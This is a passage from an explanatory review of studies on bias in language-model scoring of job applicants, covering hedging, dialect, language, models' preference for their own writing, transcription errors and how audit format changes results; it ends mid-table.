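The second case is extreme, and both are based on a sample of 50 words. Still, they show that researchers can infer little about the effect on women from the average penalty for hedging until they know which hedges cause it. A better test would be to remove two hedges per 1,000 words from real interview transcripts and measure the change in score.

It is also uncertain how much men and women differ in interviews. *Gendered verbal behaviour in gatekeeping encounters*, a bachelor's thesis from Stockholm University, compared men's and women's use of hedges and four other features of speech in 40 job interviews, and found no significant difference in most of the five. A student thesis with 40 interviews is weak evidence, but so is a gap of 1.78 hedges per 1,000 words from another thesis. A hedging penalty most hurts people who hedge far more than average, and they include both men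 and women.

### When confidence is relevant to the job

Penalizing hedged answers is bias only if hedging is irrelevant to the job, and sometimes it is relevant. One of the three pairs of answers that the researchers told models to rate equally is about preparing for the interview. The confident candidate has researched the company and learned about its recent expansion, while the hedged candidate did "some research" and believes they "saw something about a recent expansion". An interviewer checking whether candidates have prepared could reasonably prefer the first answer, because the second suggests a weaker grasp of the facts.

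Other hedges are accurate. Asked where they would be in five years, one candidate began "I hope to grow my skills", and a model rated the answer 2 and labelled it vague. Nobody knows where they will be in five years, so "I hope to" is more accurate than "I will". The applicant who volunteered at the gurdwara might write, "I think he was angry because he had waited so long." She can't be certain what another person felt, and a customer-support adviser who remembers this may do the job better.

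How confident an answer should sound depends on the job. Someone who takes emergency calls has to give instructions without wavering, but an auditor who presents a guess as a fact can do real damage, and a model that rewards certainty favors applicants who bluff. The rubric in the hedging experiment covered clarity, relevance and depth, but not confidence. With a rubric like that, a model may score confidence even though the employer never chose to measure it. An employer that wants confident staff could add confidence to the rubric and check whether it predicts performance in that job.

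### Testing dialect with matched guises

Dialect is a stronger sign of group membership than hedging, and sociolinguists have long studied how people react to it. In a **matched-guise test**, listeners hear recordings in two dialects or languages and rate the speakers' intelligence, friendliness or other traits. In the strictest version, the same person makes both recordings, so differences in the ratings reflect attitudes to the dialect.

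In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for language models. They studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. For example, "they be feelin too real" uses "be" for something that happens regularly, where standard American English has "they feel too real". They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard American English translation, and a second set of unpaired tweets in both dialects.

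They put each tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given word. For paired tweets, the comparison is:

association = average of log (probability of the word after the African American English tweet / probability after the standard English tweet)

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.003 after the first tweet and 0.002 after the second. The ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.41, so the model associates the word more with African American English. A negative logarithm would mean a stronger association with standard English.

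The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4. To study employability, they replaced the personality words with 84 occupations. The average association was −0.046, so the models were, on average, slightly less likely to link speakers of African American English with a job. If the figure is an average of natural logarithms, the probability was about 4.5% lower. The differences between jobs were clearer. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest associations with African American English, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. A job's association with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in occupational prestige.

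A general dislike of non-standard writing did not adequately explain the stereotypes, because neither Appalachian English nor text with random errors produced the same pattern. Features of African American English, such as "ain't" or "finna" (about to), each triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

The same models described Black people favourably when the researchers asked about them directly. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the words most strongly associated with African Americans were all positive, such as "brilliant", while those most strongly associated with African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". If most recent models slightly favour Black-coded names because they were trained not to disparage minorities, that training may not extend to how they judge the way members of those groups write. A model could therefore favour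 an applicant called Jamal who writes standard English and penalise one who writes in African American English.

The employment results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and their task was to guess a person's occupation from a single tweet. They had no job description, no rubric and no other information about the person, so even a weak stereotype could decide the answer.

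### Two dialects side by side

Newer models also rate the dialect lower, and the gap usually grows when they rate both versions together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The models rated each tweet, both on its own and alongside its counterpart, from 1 to 5 on six positive and six negative traits, including intelligence, politeness, articulation and laziness.

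The researchers measured the gap with a version of Cohen's d, which divides the average difference between paired ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. If African American English tweets scored 0.3 points lower on average for articulation and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, d would be 0.6. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

When the models rated the tweets separately, they favored standard English on nearly every trait. The gap for articulation was medium-sized in all three models (d of about 0.59 to 0.69), while the gap for determination was below 0.2. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the tweets together, its d values rose by 52% on average, and every trait except determination showed a large effect. The gaps also grew for most traits in the other two models. However, other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase,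 so it may not hold for models in general.

The study also reports the average size of the difference within pairs, ignoring its direction, and treats any value above zero as evidence of bias. The d values are better evidence because they keep the direction, so random differences between runs can cancel out. The researchers reduced this noise by taking the most common of five ratings, but could not eliminate it.

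In some tests, the researchers named the dialect of each tweet, which widened the gaps in the side-by-side ratings for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that models describe Black people favourably when asked directly. Developers may have trained models to be careful when a prompt names a group of people, as in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, but not when it names a dialect.

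Comparing texts side by side resembles ranking a shortlist, so the result is relevant to hiring, but the effect is probably larger in this test than it would be in hiring, for two reasons. First, the texts in each pair express the same thought and differ in almost nothing but dialect, while real applicants also differ in experience, examples and much else. Second, the texts are tweets, and people write more formally when they apply for a job. Hofmann and colleagues found weaker stereotypes for texts with fewer dialect features, so a cover letter with one or two should produce a smaller effect than a tweet full of them. Transcripts of spoken interviews may fall somewhere in between, because people edit their speech less than their writing. Kondapally and colleagues note that they measured associations with traits, not hiring decisions.

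Job relevance also depends on the trait being rated. If a job involves writing to customers in standard English, an employer may care whether an applicant can do so, but that is no reason to accept a lower intelligence rating when the two texts express the same thought.

There is less evidence about other dialects. Kondapally and colleagues cite Bui and colleagues (2025), who found that models attach more negative traits to speakers of some German dialects than to speakers of standard German. No study described here had a model score the same job application written in two dialects, which would be the most direct test.

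### The same content in different languages

A multilingual model can score the same answer differently depending on its language, which may affect applicants when employers accept answers in more than one. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four models rate replies to questions from 1 to 5 in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom.

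Models scored replies more generously in languages with little text on the web, even though they generally work less well in those languages. English was among the lowest-scoring languages for most of the models tested. The researchers suspect that models have a less definite standard for good writing in languages they handle less well, and so judge it less strictly. Models did give higher scores when they were less certain about a text, but this uncertainty did not explain the whole difference between languages.

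Differences of this size can change who passes. When the researchers set one cut-off for all languages at the median score, the pass rates given by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini differed by up to 19.6 percentage points between languages for texts about safety, and by up to 14.0 points for difficult chat questions. Models usually picked the better of two replies in the same language, often more than 90% of the time, so an employer who compares applicants only within each language could easily miss the problem.

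The texts were general questions, reasoning problems and safety tests, not job applications. The researchers also translated the rubric, so its language changed along with that of the reply. An employer that uses an English rubric for every applicant might get different results. Generous scoring of Hindi also would not help an Indian applicant who answers in English. The Indian job seekers in Rao and colleagues' study answered in English and scored lower than the British and Irish group, for reasons the experiment could not separate.

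### Do models prefer their own writing?

An applicant may write or polish a résumé with the same model that the employer uses to score it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives the applicant an advantage. They removed the opening summary from 2,245 real résumés written before AI writing tools were common, and had several models write a new summary from the rest of each résumé. Each model then chose the stronger of its own summary and the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

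Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to the human ones, choosing them between 63% and 99% of the time. The paper reports this preference as the difference between how often a model chose its own version and how often it chose the human one, which ranged from 26 to 98 percentage points.

The models may simply have written better summaries. The human ones ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, and some were probably poor. Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways, first by using a statistical model to adjust for length, word choice, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the difference was still 82 points for GPT-4o, meaning it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time over a human one with the same measured features. The difference was at least 67 points for the other large models, compared with 28 for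 Mistral 7B and 12 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

Second, the researchers asked people to choose the better summary in each pair without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when people preferred the human version. This is the stronger control, because counting words and measuring tone can miss whether a summary is specific or persuasive. But it was small, with three people each judging 30 pairs per comparison.

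The preference also appeared when the models only polished the applicant's own summary and were told to preserve the experience and qualifications it described. It was generally weaker, but still above 90 points for some models. This version of the experiment matters most for hiring because many applicants use language models this way. It also shows that the preference did not come only from facts the models added from elsewhere in the résumé.

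It is less clear that models prefer their own writing to that of other models. After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5. Llama showed little preference either way, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Much of the advantage over human writing may therefore come from a polished style that many models share. Researchers could test this by having a model choose between a human summary and one by a different model, a comparison missing from the published experiment.

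Applicants would gain from using almost any model if the employer's model gives higher scores to a style that language models share, but they would have to guess which model the employer uses if it gives higher scores to its own writing.

### Applicants who write without a model

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round they took five candidates and entered each one twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the scoring model. The model then picked four of the ten résumés. Depending on the occupation, candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist with the model's summary than with the human one. Sales and accounting had the largest gaps, and agriculture and the automotive trade had some of the smallest.

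If the 60% figure is a ratio of selection rates, the model gave about 2.5 of the four places to its own summaries and 1.5 to human ones. The selection-rate ratio would be 0.63, well below the four-fifths threshold. People who write their own résumés are not a legally protected group, so this gap alone would not be disparate impact. It could become disparate impact if some protected groups, such as older applicants, used AI writing tools less. The experiment did not measure who uses these tools, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

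The simulation probably overstates the disadvantage of writing your own summary in a real applicant pool. Each human summary competed with a model's version of the same résumé, so the candidates had equal qualifications. Among real applicants, differences in experience would decide many of the places. The advantage of using a model would also shrink as more people used one, because fewer applicants would be competing without it.

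A writing tool could remove other penalties for some applicants. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. A model that polishes a cover letter is therefore likely to replace the dialect with standard English, and it can remove hedges if the applicant asks. An applicant without such a tool would keep the features that models mark down and miss any bonus for polished prose. Polishing a résumé would not help in a live interview, where the model scores a transcript of what the applicant said.

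## Score gaps between real groups of speakers and writers

When researchers rewrite an answer, they choose what changes. Real applicants describe different events and have different amounts of experience, and in a recorded interview, speech-recognition software transcribes their words before the model scores them. A score gap between groups of real people can therefore reflect what they said, how they said it, how accurately the software transcribed it and how the model judged it.

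### Indian and British interview transcripts

After some recordings failed, Rao and colleagues had 99 transcripts from Indian job seekers and 95 from job seekers in the UK and Ireland. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each anonymised transcript for a generic professional role, without a job description.

The researchers compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the transcripts by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Dividing the published test statistic by the number of Indian–UK pairs (99 × 95 = 9,405) gives the probability that a randomly chosen UK transcript outscores a randomly chosen Indian one, counting a tie as half. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

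| Quality | UK transcript scores higher, GPT-4o | UK transcript scores higher, Gemini | UK advantage after language controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% | 0.444 points |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% | 0.490 points |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% | 0.275 points |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% | 0.826 points |

All of these gaps were statistically significant except Gemini's for self-promotion.

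The last column gives a regression estimate of how much higher a UK transcript scored than an Indian one with the same vocabulary variety, average sentence length, readability, frequency of hedging words, and frequency of assertive words. For hireability, these five features and the applicant's group together explained only about 23% of the variation in scores.

Hedging had no significant effect on any of the four scores, and its estimated effects were slightly positive. Hedged answers received a large penalty in the simulated software-engineering interviews described earlier, but those answers were probably hedged much more heavily than ordinary speech.

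Rao and colleagues also conclude that the models penalise long sentences, which could disadvantage speakers of formal Indian English. Their figures don't support this. They measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which already includes sentence length:

readability = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

In the regression, each extra word per sentence lowers hireability by 0.014 points, and each extra point of readability lowers it by 0.016. If an applicant's sentences become ten words longer and the words stay the same length, the direct effect is −0.14 points, but readability falls by 10.15, which adds back 0.16, so the two effects almost cancel. The model appears to give higher scores for longer words, with a gain of about 0.14 points for an extra tenth of a syllable per word. Because the answers were spoken, average sentence length also depends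 partly on where the transcription software put the full stops.

### Changing the names on the Indian transcripts

Rao and colleagues then tested whether names affected the scores. They took 50 of the Indian transcripts and made eight versions of each, with names that suggested a man or a woman, a North or South Indian, and an upper or lower caste. They used 60 names, and GPT-4o scored all 400 versions.

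Neither caste nor region had a significant effect on any of the four scores. Gender had a small effect on hireability (p = 0.031) and positive impression (p = 0.034), but neither difference was significant when the researchers compared men and women directly and corrected for multiple comparisons. With four scores and three characteristics, they ran 12 tests, so one or two results at this level are weak evidence.

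All the names were Indian, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would score the same transcript higher if the speaker had a British name. It also provides little evidence about the gap between the two countries, which appeared in transcripts with no names.

### Why the gap does not isolate bias

The Indian participants were all young students, while half of the UK group were 30 or older, so the groups probably differed in work experience. The rubric defined storytelling as a narrative that sets out a situation, a task, an action and a result, and people who have held jobs have more such stories to tell. The difference in experience could explain why the gap was largest in storytelling and smallest in self-promotion, but so could a model bias toward British ways of telling a story.

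Speech recognition errors may have added to the gap. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's Whisper, which can be less accurate for non-Western accents. They checked 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most errors were in names of people, places and organisations, which anonymisation then removed. Other errors may have remained, particularly in the Indian transcripts.

The researchers acknowledge these problems and that they had no human ratings to compare with the models' scores. They still find the gap concerning because both groups were "randomly selected job seekers". But one group came from a single university and the other from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Neither group is a random sample of a country's job seekers, and recruiting them this way doesn't make their interviews equally good.

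### What would separate bias from quality

To find out how much of such a gap is bias, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the model. They could have experienced recruiters rate corrected transcripts without knowing who the speakers were, or they could follow the applicants and measure how well they later did the job. They could then compare the model's scores for people of equal measured quality:

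model score = a + b × quality + c × group

Here group is 1 for UK applicants and 0 for Indian ones, and c is the remaining advantage of a UK applicant over an Indian applicant of the same quality. Differences in quality would explain the gap if c were close to zero, and almost none of it if c stayed near 0.444. Rao and colleagues' regression has the same form but controls for features of language instead of quality.

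This comparison has a trap, because any measure of quality contains errors. Suppose one group's true average is 3.5 and the other's is 3.0, and recruiters' ratings have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in ratings within each group reflects real differences in quality. An applicant whom the recruiters rate 3 probably belongs somewhere between that rating and their group's average:

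- Higher-scoring group: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 3.2
- Lower-scoring group: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 3.0

A model that judged quality perfectly would still give the first group 0.2 points more at the same recruiter rating, so it would look biased. This false gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the reliability of the recruiter ratings. Using more raters or a finer rating scale can shrink it.

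Recruiters can be biased, and they may recognise a group from its phrasing even without seeing names. Comparing scores with later job performance avoids some of this problem, but supervisors' ratings can also be biased, and employers have them only for the people they hired.

### Essays by writers with eleven first languages

Essay scoring comes closer to this standard because trained people have already marked large collections of essays. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. Gayed scored them with Google's Gemma 3 27B, after fine-tuning it on 480 other essays with human marks. This is a recent open language model, but the fine-tuning makes it different from a chat model that an employer simply prompts.

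At least two trained raters had marked each essay from 1 to 5. The public collection gives only three bands: low (2 or below), medium (between 2 and 4) and high (4 or above). The model chose the same band as the raters for 78% of essays and was almost never more than one band away.

Within each band, the model scored writers from European-language backgrounds (German, French, Italian and Spanish) above those from East Asian ones (Chinese, Japanese and Korean). The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones. Of the essays that human raters placed in the high band, the model did the same for 85.6% of those by German speakers but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. If a course or employer required a high band, nearly half of the Japanese speakers whom human raters placed there would have missed out.

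The mix of speakers in the 480 training essays doesn't explain the pattern. Korean speakers wrote 56 of the essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed says that two explanations remain. The model may be marking down features common among East Asian writers, or the European essays may be better within each band, since the "high" band includes both essays that deserve 4.0 and essays that deserve 5.0. Suppose 40% of one group's high essays deserve 4.0, 30% deserve 4.5 and 30% deserve 5.0, while another group's split is 70%, 20% and 10%. The averages are 4.45 and 4.20, so even a perfect scorer would rate the first group 0.25 points higher within the band, which is most of the 0.30-point gap that Gayed found.

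Gayed's figures for each language make this explanation more likely. For each group, the table shows the share of essays that people rated high and how far the model's scores deviated on average from the rest of the band, in standard deviations.

| First language | Rated high by people | Model's deviation within band |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
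| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.94. Hindi speakers, whom people rated highly, gained almost as much as French speakers, while Italian speakers gained nothing. Coarse bands would produce this pattern, because a group with more high essays will usually also have better essays within each band. A general preference for European writers explains the pattern less well. The correlation can't rule out bias, since a penalty for features common in the lower-rated groups would look similar. The raters' original half-point scores or new human ratings of some of the essays could settle the question.

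### When a model recognises a non-native writer

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) used essays by American school pupils that trained raters had marked on a finer scale, from 1 to 6. In one session, GPT-4o guessed whether each writer was a native English speaker. In a separate session, it scored the essay using a rubric and three marked examples. The researchers then compared its scores with the human ones for 5,592 essays on six topics.

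GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a pupil was a native speaker 82% of the time on average. Always guessing "native" would have been right for 90% of the essays, because only 561 of the writers were non-native speakers. The model did better than that on only one topic, which had by far the most non-native writers. On another topic it was wrong about roughly 115 of the 875 pupils, but only 26 were non-native speakers, so it must have mistaken many native speakers for non-native ones.

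Among pupils whose language background GPT-4o identified correctly, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.213 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the other pupils, the errors were slightly smaller for non-native speakers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's ability to identify a writer's background contributes to biased scoring.

The gap may also come from how the researchers divided the pupils. The non-native speakers whom the model recognises probably make the most noticeable errors in English, while the native speakers it recognises probably write fluently. The comparison is therefore between weaker and stronger English, and GPT-4o may be less accurate on essays with many errors, whoever wrote them. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the human score, but essays with the same score can still contain different numbers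 of errors. A better comparison would match native and non-native writers on both the human score and the number of errors.

A larger error can raise a score as well as lower it. Yang and colleagues report how far the model's scores were from the human raters' scores, but their regression doesn't make clear whether the model scored non-native speakers too harshly or too generously. They also cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues, which found that GPT-4's scoring of short essays didn't differ significantly by the writer's gender or first language. The essay studies show that errors can differ between language groups, but they don't show that current models give non-native writers lower scores than native writers of equal ability.

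### The same email from a learner and a native speaker

In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) avoided most of the problem of unequal content by using emails that learners of Japanese had written to ask for a recommendation letter, ask for more time or decline a request. Native speakers had rewritten each email, keeping its meaning. The learners' first languages were English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish.

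In the human experiment, 1,536 native speakers each read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, grouped into fluency, status (intelligent, competent, educated) and solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate). Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated both versions of 145 emails on the same scales. Neither the people nor the models received information about the writers.

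People rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status and 0.49 lower for solidarity. All six models also rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4's fluency gap was the closest to the human one, at 0.95, and its status gap was slightly larger than the human one, at 0.62. Every model had a smaller solidarity gap than people did.

The lower fluency ratings are expected and may be accurate. The lower status ratings are harder to defend, because making a request in a second language doesn't make a learner less intelligent. An employer who needs polished Japanese can reasonably score the language, but if the rubric also scores competence, the same errors could count twice. It is less clear whether the solidarity ratings are justified. Politeness in Japanese depends heavily on word choice, so the native rewrites may have been more considerate, and Orita and colleagues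 acknowledge that small differences in formality may remain.

The models' competence ratings differed clearly between learners and native speakers, but their written explanations did not reveal this gap. In them, the models mostly commented on the language and mentioned the writer's competence in no more than 11% of cases.

All six models also rated learners differently according to their first language, in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and scale. The human ratings showed no significant difference, though they came close on at least one scale (p = 0.055). Orita and colleagues suggest that models respond more closely to the text than people do. A difference may also have been easier to detect in the models' ratings, because each model rated every email by one consistent standard. Each person rated only one email, so differences between raters could have hidden a small effect.

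This is the strongest evidence here that current models judge a person by how well they write in a second language. It also weakens the case for using human ratings as the standard of quality. A model that agreed perfectly with these 1,536 people would reproduce their view that learners are less intelligent. Expert raters with a job-related rubric may do better than members of the public giving first impressions, but researchers would have to test that.

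### Errors in transcribed speech

In a spoken interview, errors can enter before the model reads anything. Researchers measure them with the **word error rate**:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words spoken

If an applicant says "I calmed the visitor down" and the software transcribes this as "I came the visitor down", it has got one of the five words wrong, an error rate of 0.20.

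In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and colleagues at Amazon measured these rates for a spoken test of workplace skills. They had professional transcribers check 1,200 minutes of recordings. Even after the team had adjusted it, Amazon's software had an error rate of 0.11 for American accents, 0.18 for Indian accents and 0.21 for Chinese accents, or about 11, 18 and 21 errors in a 100-word answer. The rate was also higher for men (0.16) than for women (0.11).

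Speech-recognition errors don't necessarily change scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, transcribed two sets of mock video interviews (1,014 and 414 recordings) by hand and with four speech-recognition systems. The commercial systems' accuracy differed significantly between groups in nearly every comparison, including between native and non-native English speakers and between White interviewees and people of colour. But when the researchers trained scoring models on the different transcripts, the errors caused no meaningful bias in the scores.

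Their result is reassuring for scoring models trained on interviews, which can learn to rely on words that are still transcribed correctly when the transcription is poor. It may not hold for a general-purpose language model prompted to rate how clear an answer is, because a garbled sentence looks like an unclear one. Human reviewers may not correct the problem, since *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that errors in automatic subtitles lower evaluations of both the speaker and the content. Employers could test their own systems by comparing the scores for the raw and hand-corrected transcripts of the same interview. Rao and colleagues could have used the same check to measure how much of their gap came from Whisper.

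### Do automated scores match human ones?

Personnel psychologists have studied the automated scoring of applicants' answers for years, mostly with methods older than today's language models, and their results are generally favourable. In *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, Koenig and colleagues (2023) bring together six such projects from real organisations. They conclude that machine learning can score written or spoken answers as accurately as human judges, with little or no difference in pass rates between groups.

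Campion, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences*, analysed 1,828 written applications for US Air Force officer training, in which candidates described their past jobs, achievements, interests and goals. They used older forms of text analysis, which sort words and phrases into categories or themes. The text scores, combined with test results and figures such as college grades, had a correlation of about 0.60 with the selection boards' ratings, the same as between individual board members' ratings. They also predicted performance in training, even after the researchers controlled for the boards' ratings.

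Adding the text scores to mental ability tests and numerical information narrowed the differences between racial groups, probably because the text contained evidence of qualities such as leadership and social skills, on which groups differ less. This result supports asking applicants about their experience, but it doesn't show that software reads their answers without bias, a question Campion and colleagues say they did not set out to examine.

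### Amazon's scores and the limits of agreement

Liu and colleagues' Amazon study, one of the six that Koenig and colleagues collect, allows a closer look at group differences. The researchers asked recently hired employees to record answers to five workplace scenarios. Forty psychologists shared the work of rating the recordings, and the team trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the average rating from the transcripts. Unlike current models, BERT can't hold a conversation or follow a rubric in a prompt. For each skill, its scores on recordings kept out of the training correlated with the human averages at between 0.66 and 0.74.

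The next table uses Cohen's d, here the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A negative value means the group's average was below that of White employees.

| Group compared with White employees | Human scores | BERT scores |
|---|---|---|
| All Asian employees | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Asian employees who had lived mostly in English-speaking countries | −0.20 | −0.20 |
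| Asian employees who had lived mostly elsewhere | −0.56 | −0.68 |

BERT widened the gap only for people who had spent most of their lives outside English-speaking countries. This suggests that language, culture or transcription errors caused the widening, rather than a response to Asian employees in general. The overall gap fell from 0.20 to 0.18 points, but it grew relative to the spread of scores because BERT's scores were closer together. The relative gap matters more for who passes. If half of White applicants passed and scores followed a bell curve, about 33% of Asian applicants would pass on the human scores and 31% on BERT's. Most of the disadvantage was therefore already in the human ratings.

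Even these results may make the software look better than it is. The comparison includes recordings that the team used to train BERT, and BERT would match the raters more closely on those. The team also combined scores from two BERT models, one of which had been trained to reduce group differences.

The human ratings are less solid than they appear too. Two psychologists who rated the same person agreed only weakly, with single-rater reliabilities of 0.21 to 0.29. Averaging several ratings helps, by an amount that a standard formula gives:

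reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. Liu and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.94 for the averages, but the formula gives those values for 40 raters, the size of the whole team. Each employee in the analysis had only five or six raters, and for that number the formula gives about 0.57 to 0.71. Comparing employees with equal human ratings could therefore easily produce the false gap described earlier.

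Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with managers' ratings of job performance. The overall BERT score correlated with performance at 0.12, or 0.23 after statistical correction. Employees from different groups who had the same score did not differ significantly in performance, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores were unbiased. But the test had only a 41% chance of detecting a small difference for Asian employees, and about 15% for Black or Hispanic employees, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

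### From GPT-4 to later careers

Language models that receive only a prompt have a weaker record than these specially trained systems, although the evidence is old. In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the transcripts of 685 mock interviews for a management traineeship. The models' scores for interview performance were further from the recruiters' scores than if every candidate had been given the average. This was partly because the models' scores were too high, which wouldn't matter for a ranking, but the models were also poor at identifying the best candidates. When selecting fewer than ten people, they picked less than 10% of those the recruiters chose.

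GPT-4's interview scores were nevertheless consistent, with a correlation of 0.83 between two rounds of scoring the same transcripts. An employer who checked only for consistency would have found few problems.

Text-based scoring reduced one human bias. Trained observers who watched the videos tended to rate attractive people as more extraverted, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation was 0.12 for GPT-4, which read only the transcripts. But the gap between men's and women's extraversion ratings was almost the same for GPT-4 as for the observers.

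*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product and is the study that comes closest to using later outcomes as its standard. The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and had both professional recruiters and the product assess 1,019 interviews. The product scored women and underrepresented racial minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher than the recruiters did, and scored men, White applicants and Asian applicants lower. Shortlists based on its scores included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority applicants.

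Twelve months later, the researchers looked up 835 of these applicants on LinkedIn. The product's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer tended to affect how they scored the rest. This is good evidence that automated scoring can be more accurate than human scoring while favouring some disadvantaged groups.

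This result doesn't show whether the product was fair to each group. Success on LinkedIn depends on the decisions of other employers, who may discriminate, and it doesn't measure how well someone does the job. The researchers also assessed only people who completed an interview, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded one. Avery and colleagues tested a finished product, so the result can't be attributed to language models in general. A closer test of bias would compare the scores of applicants from different groups who went on to perform equally well in the same job.

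## How the format of a test changes its result

Researchers have asked language models to score one applicant, accept or reject one, choose between two, or rank several. The same model can show different bias depending on the format, so two studies that seem to disagree may have just used different formats.

The clearest demonstration comes from outside hiring. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and used the claimants' names to suggest their race and gender. In one task the model rated a single request from 1 to 5. In another it ranked several requests by priority. The results by race pointed in different directions:

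| Compared with White claimants | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower (n.s.) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

Only the Asian claimants had a clear advantage in one format and a clear disadvantage in the other, so the reversal depends on one group. The reversal is also small, since a gap of 0.067 places is equivalent to dropping one place in about one list out of 15.

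In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. Some lists were *transparent*, with requests that were identical except for the names. Others were *disguised*, with requests that also described different situations, so no single prompt looked like a bias test. When race varied, the typical model split the money equally in all of the transparent lists but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, or from 1.4% to 4.8% of an equal share.

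Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, which gives a figure above zero even for an unbiased model. The figure grows when the amounts vary more, as they do when the requests describe different situations.

### The same comparison in hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. Names were the only sign of race or gender. The models gave yes-or-no decisions, rated applications from 1 to 5, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

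The researchers used four kinds of list:

| Kind of list | Applications | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Identical | One from each of four racial groups |
| Irrelevant detail | Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | All from one group |
| Disguised | Four of different quality | One from each of four racial groups |
| Placebo | Four of different quality | All from one group |

Across the disguised lists, each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position, so neither quality nor position could explain a racial gap.

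Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test, which was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants reverses between rating and ranking. They found no such reversal. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and women). None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These are the hiring results for Black applicants, where a positive number is an advantage over White applicants:

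| Format | Gap | 95% interval |
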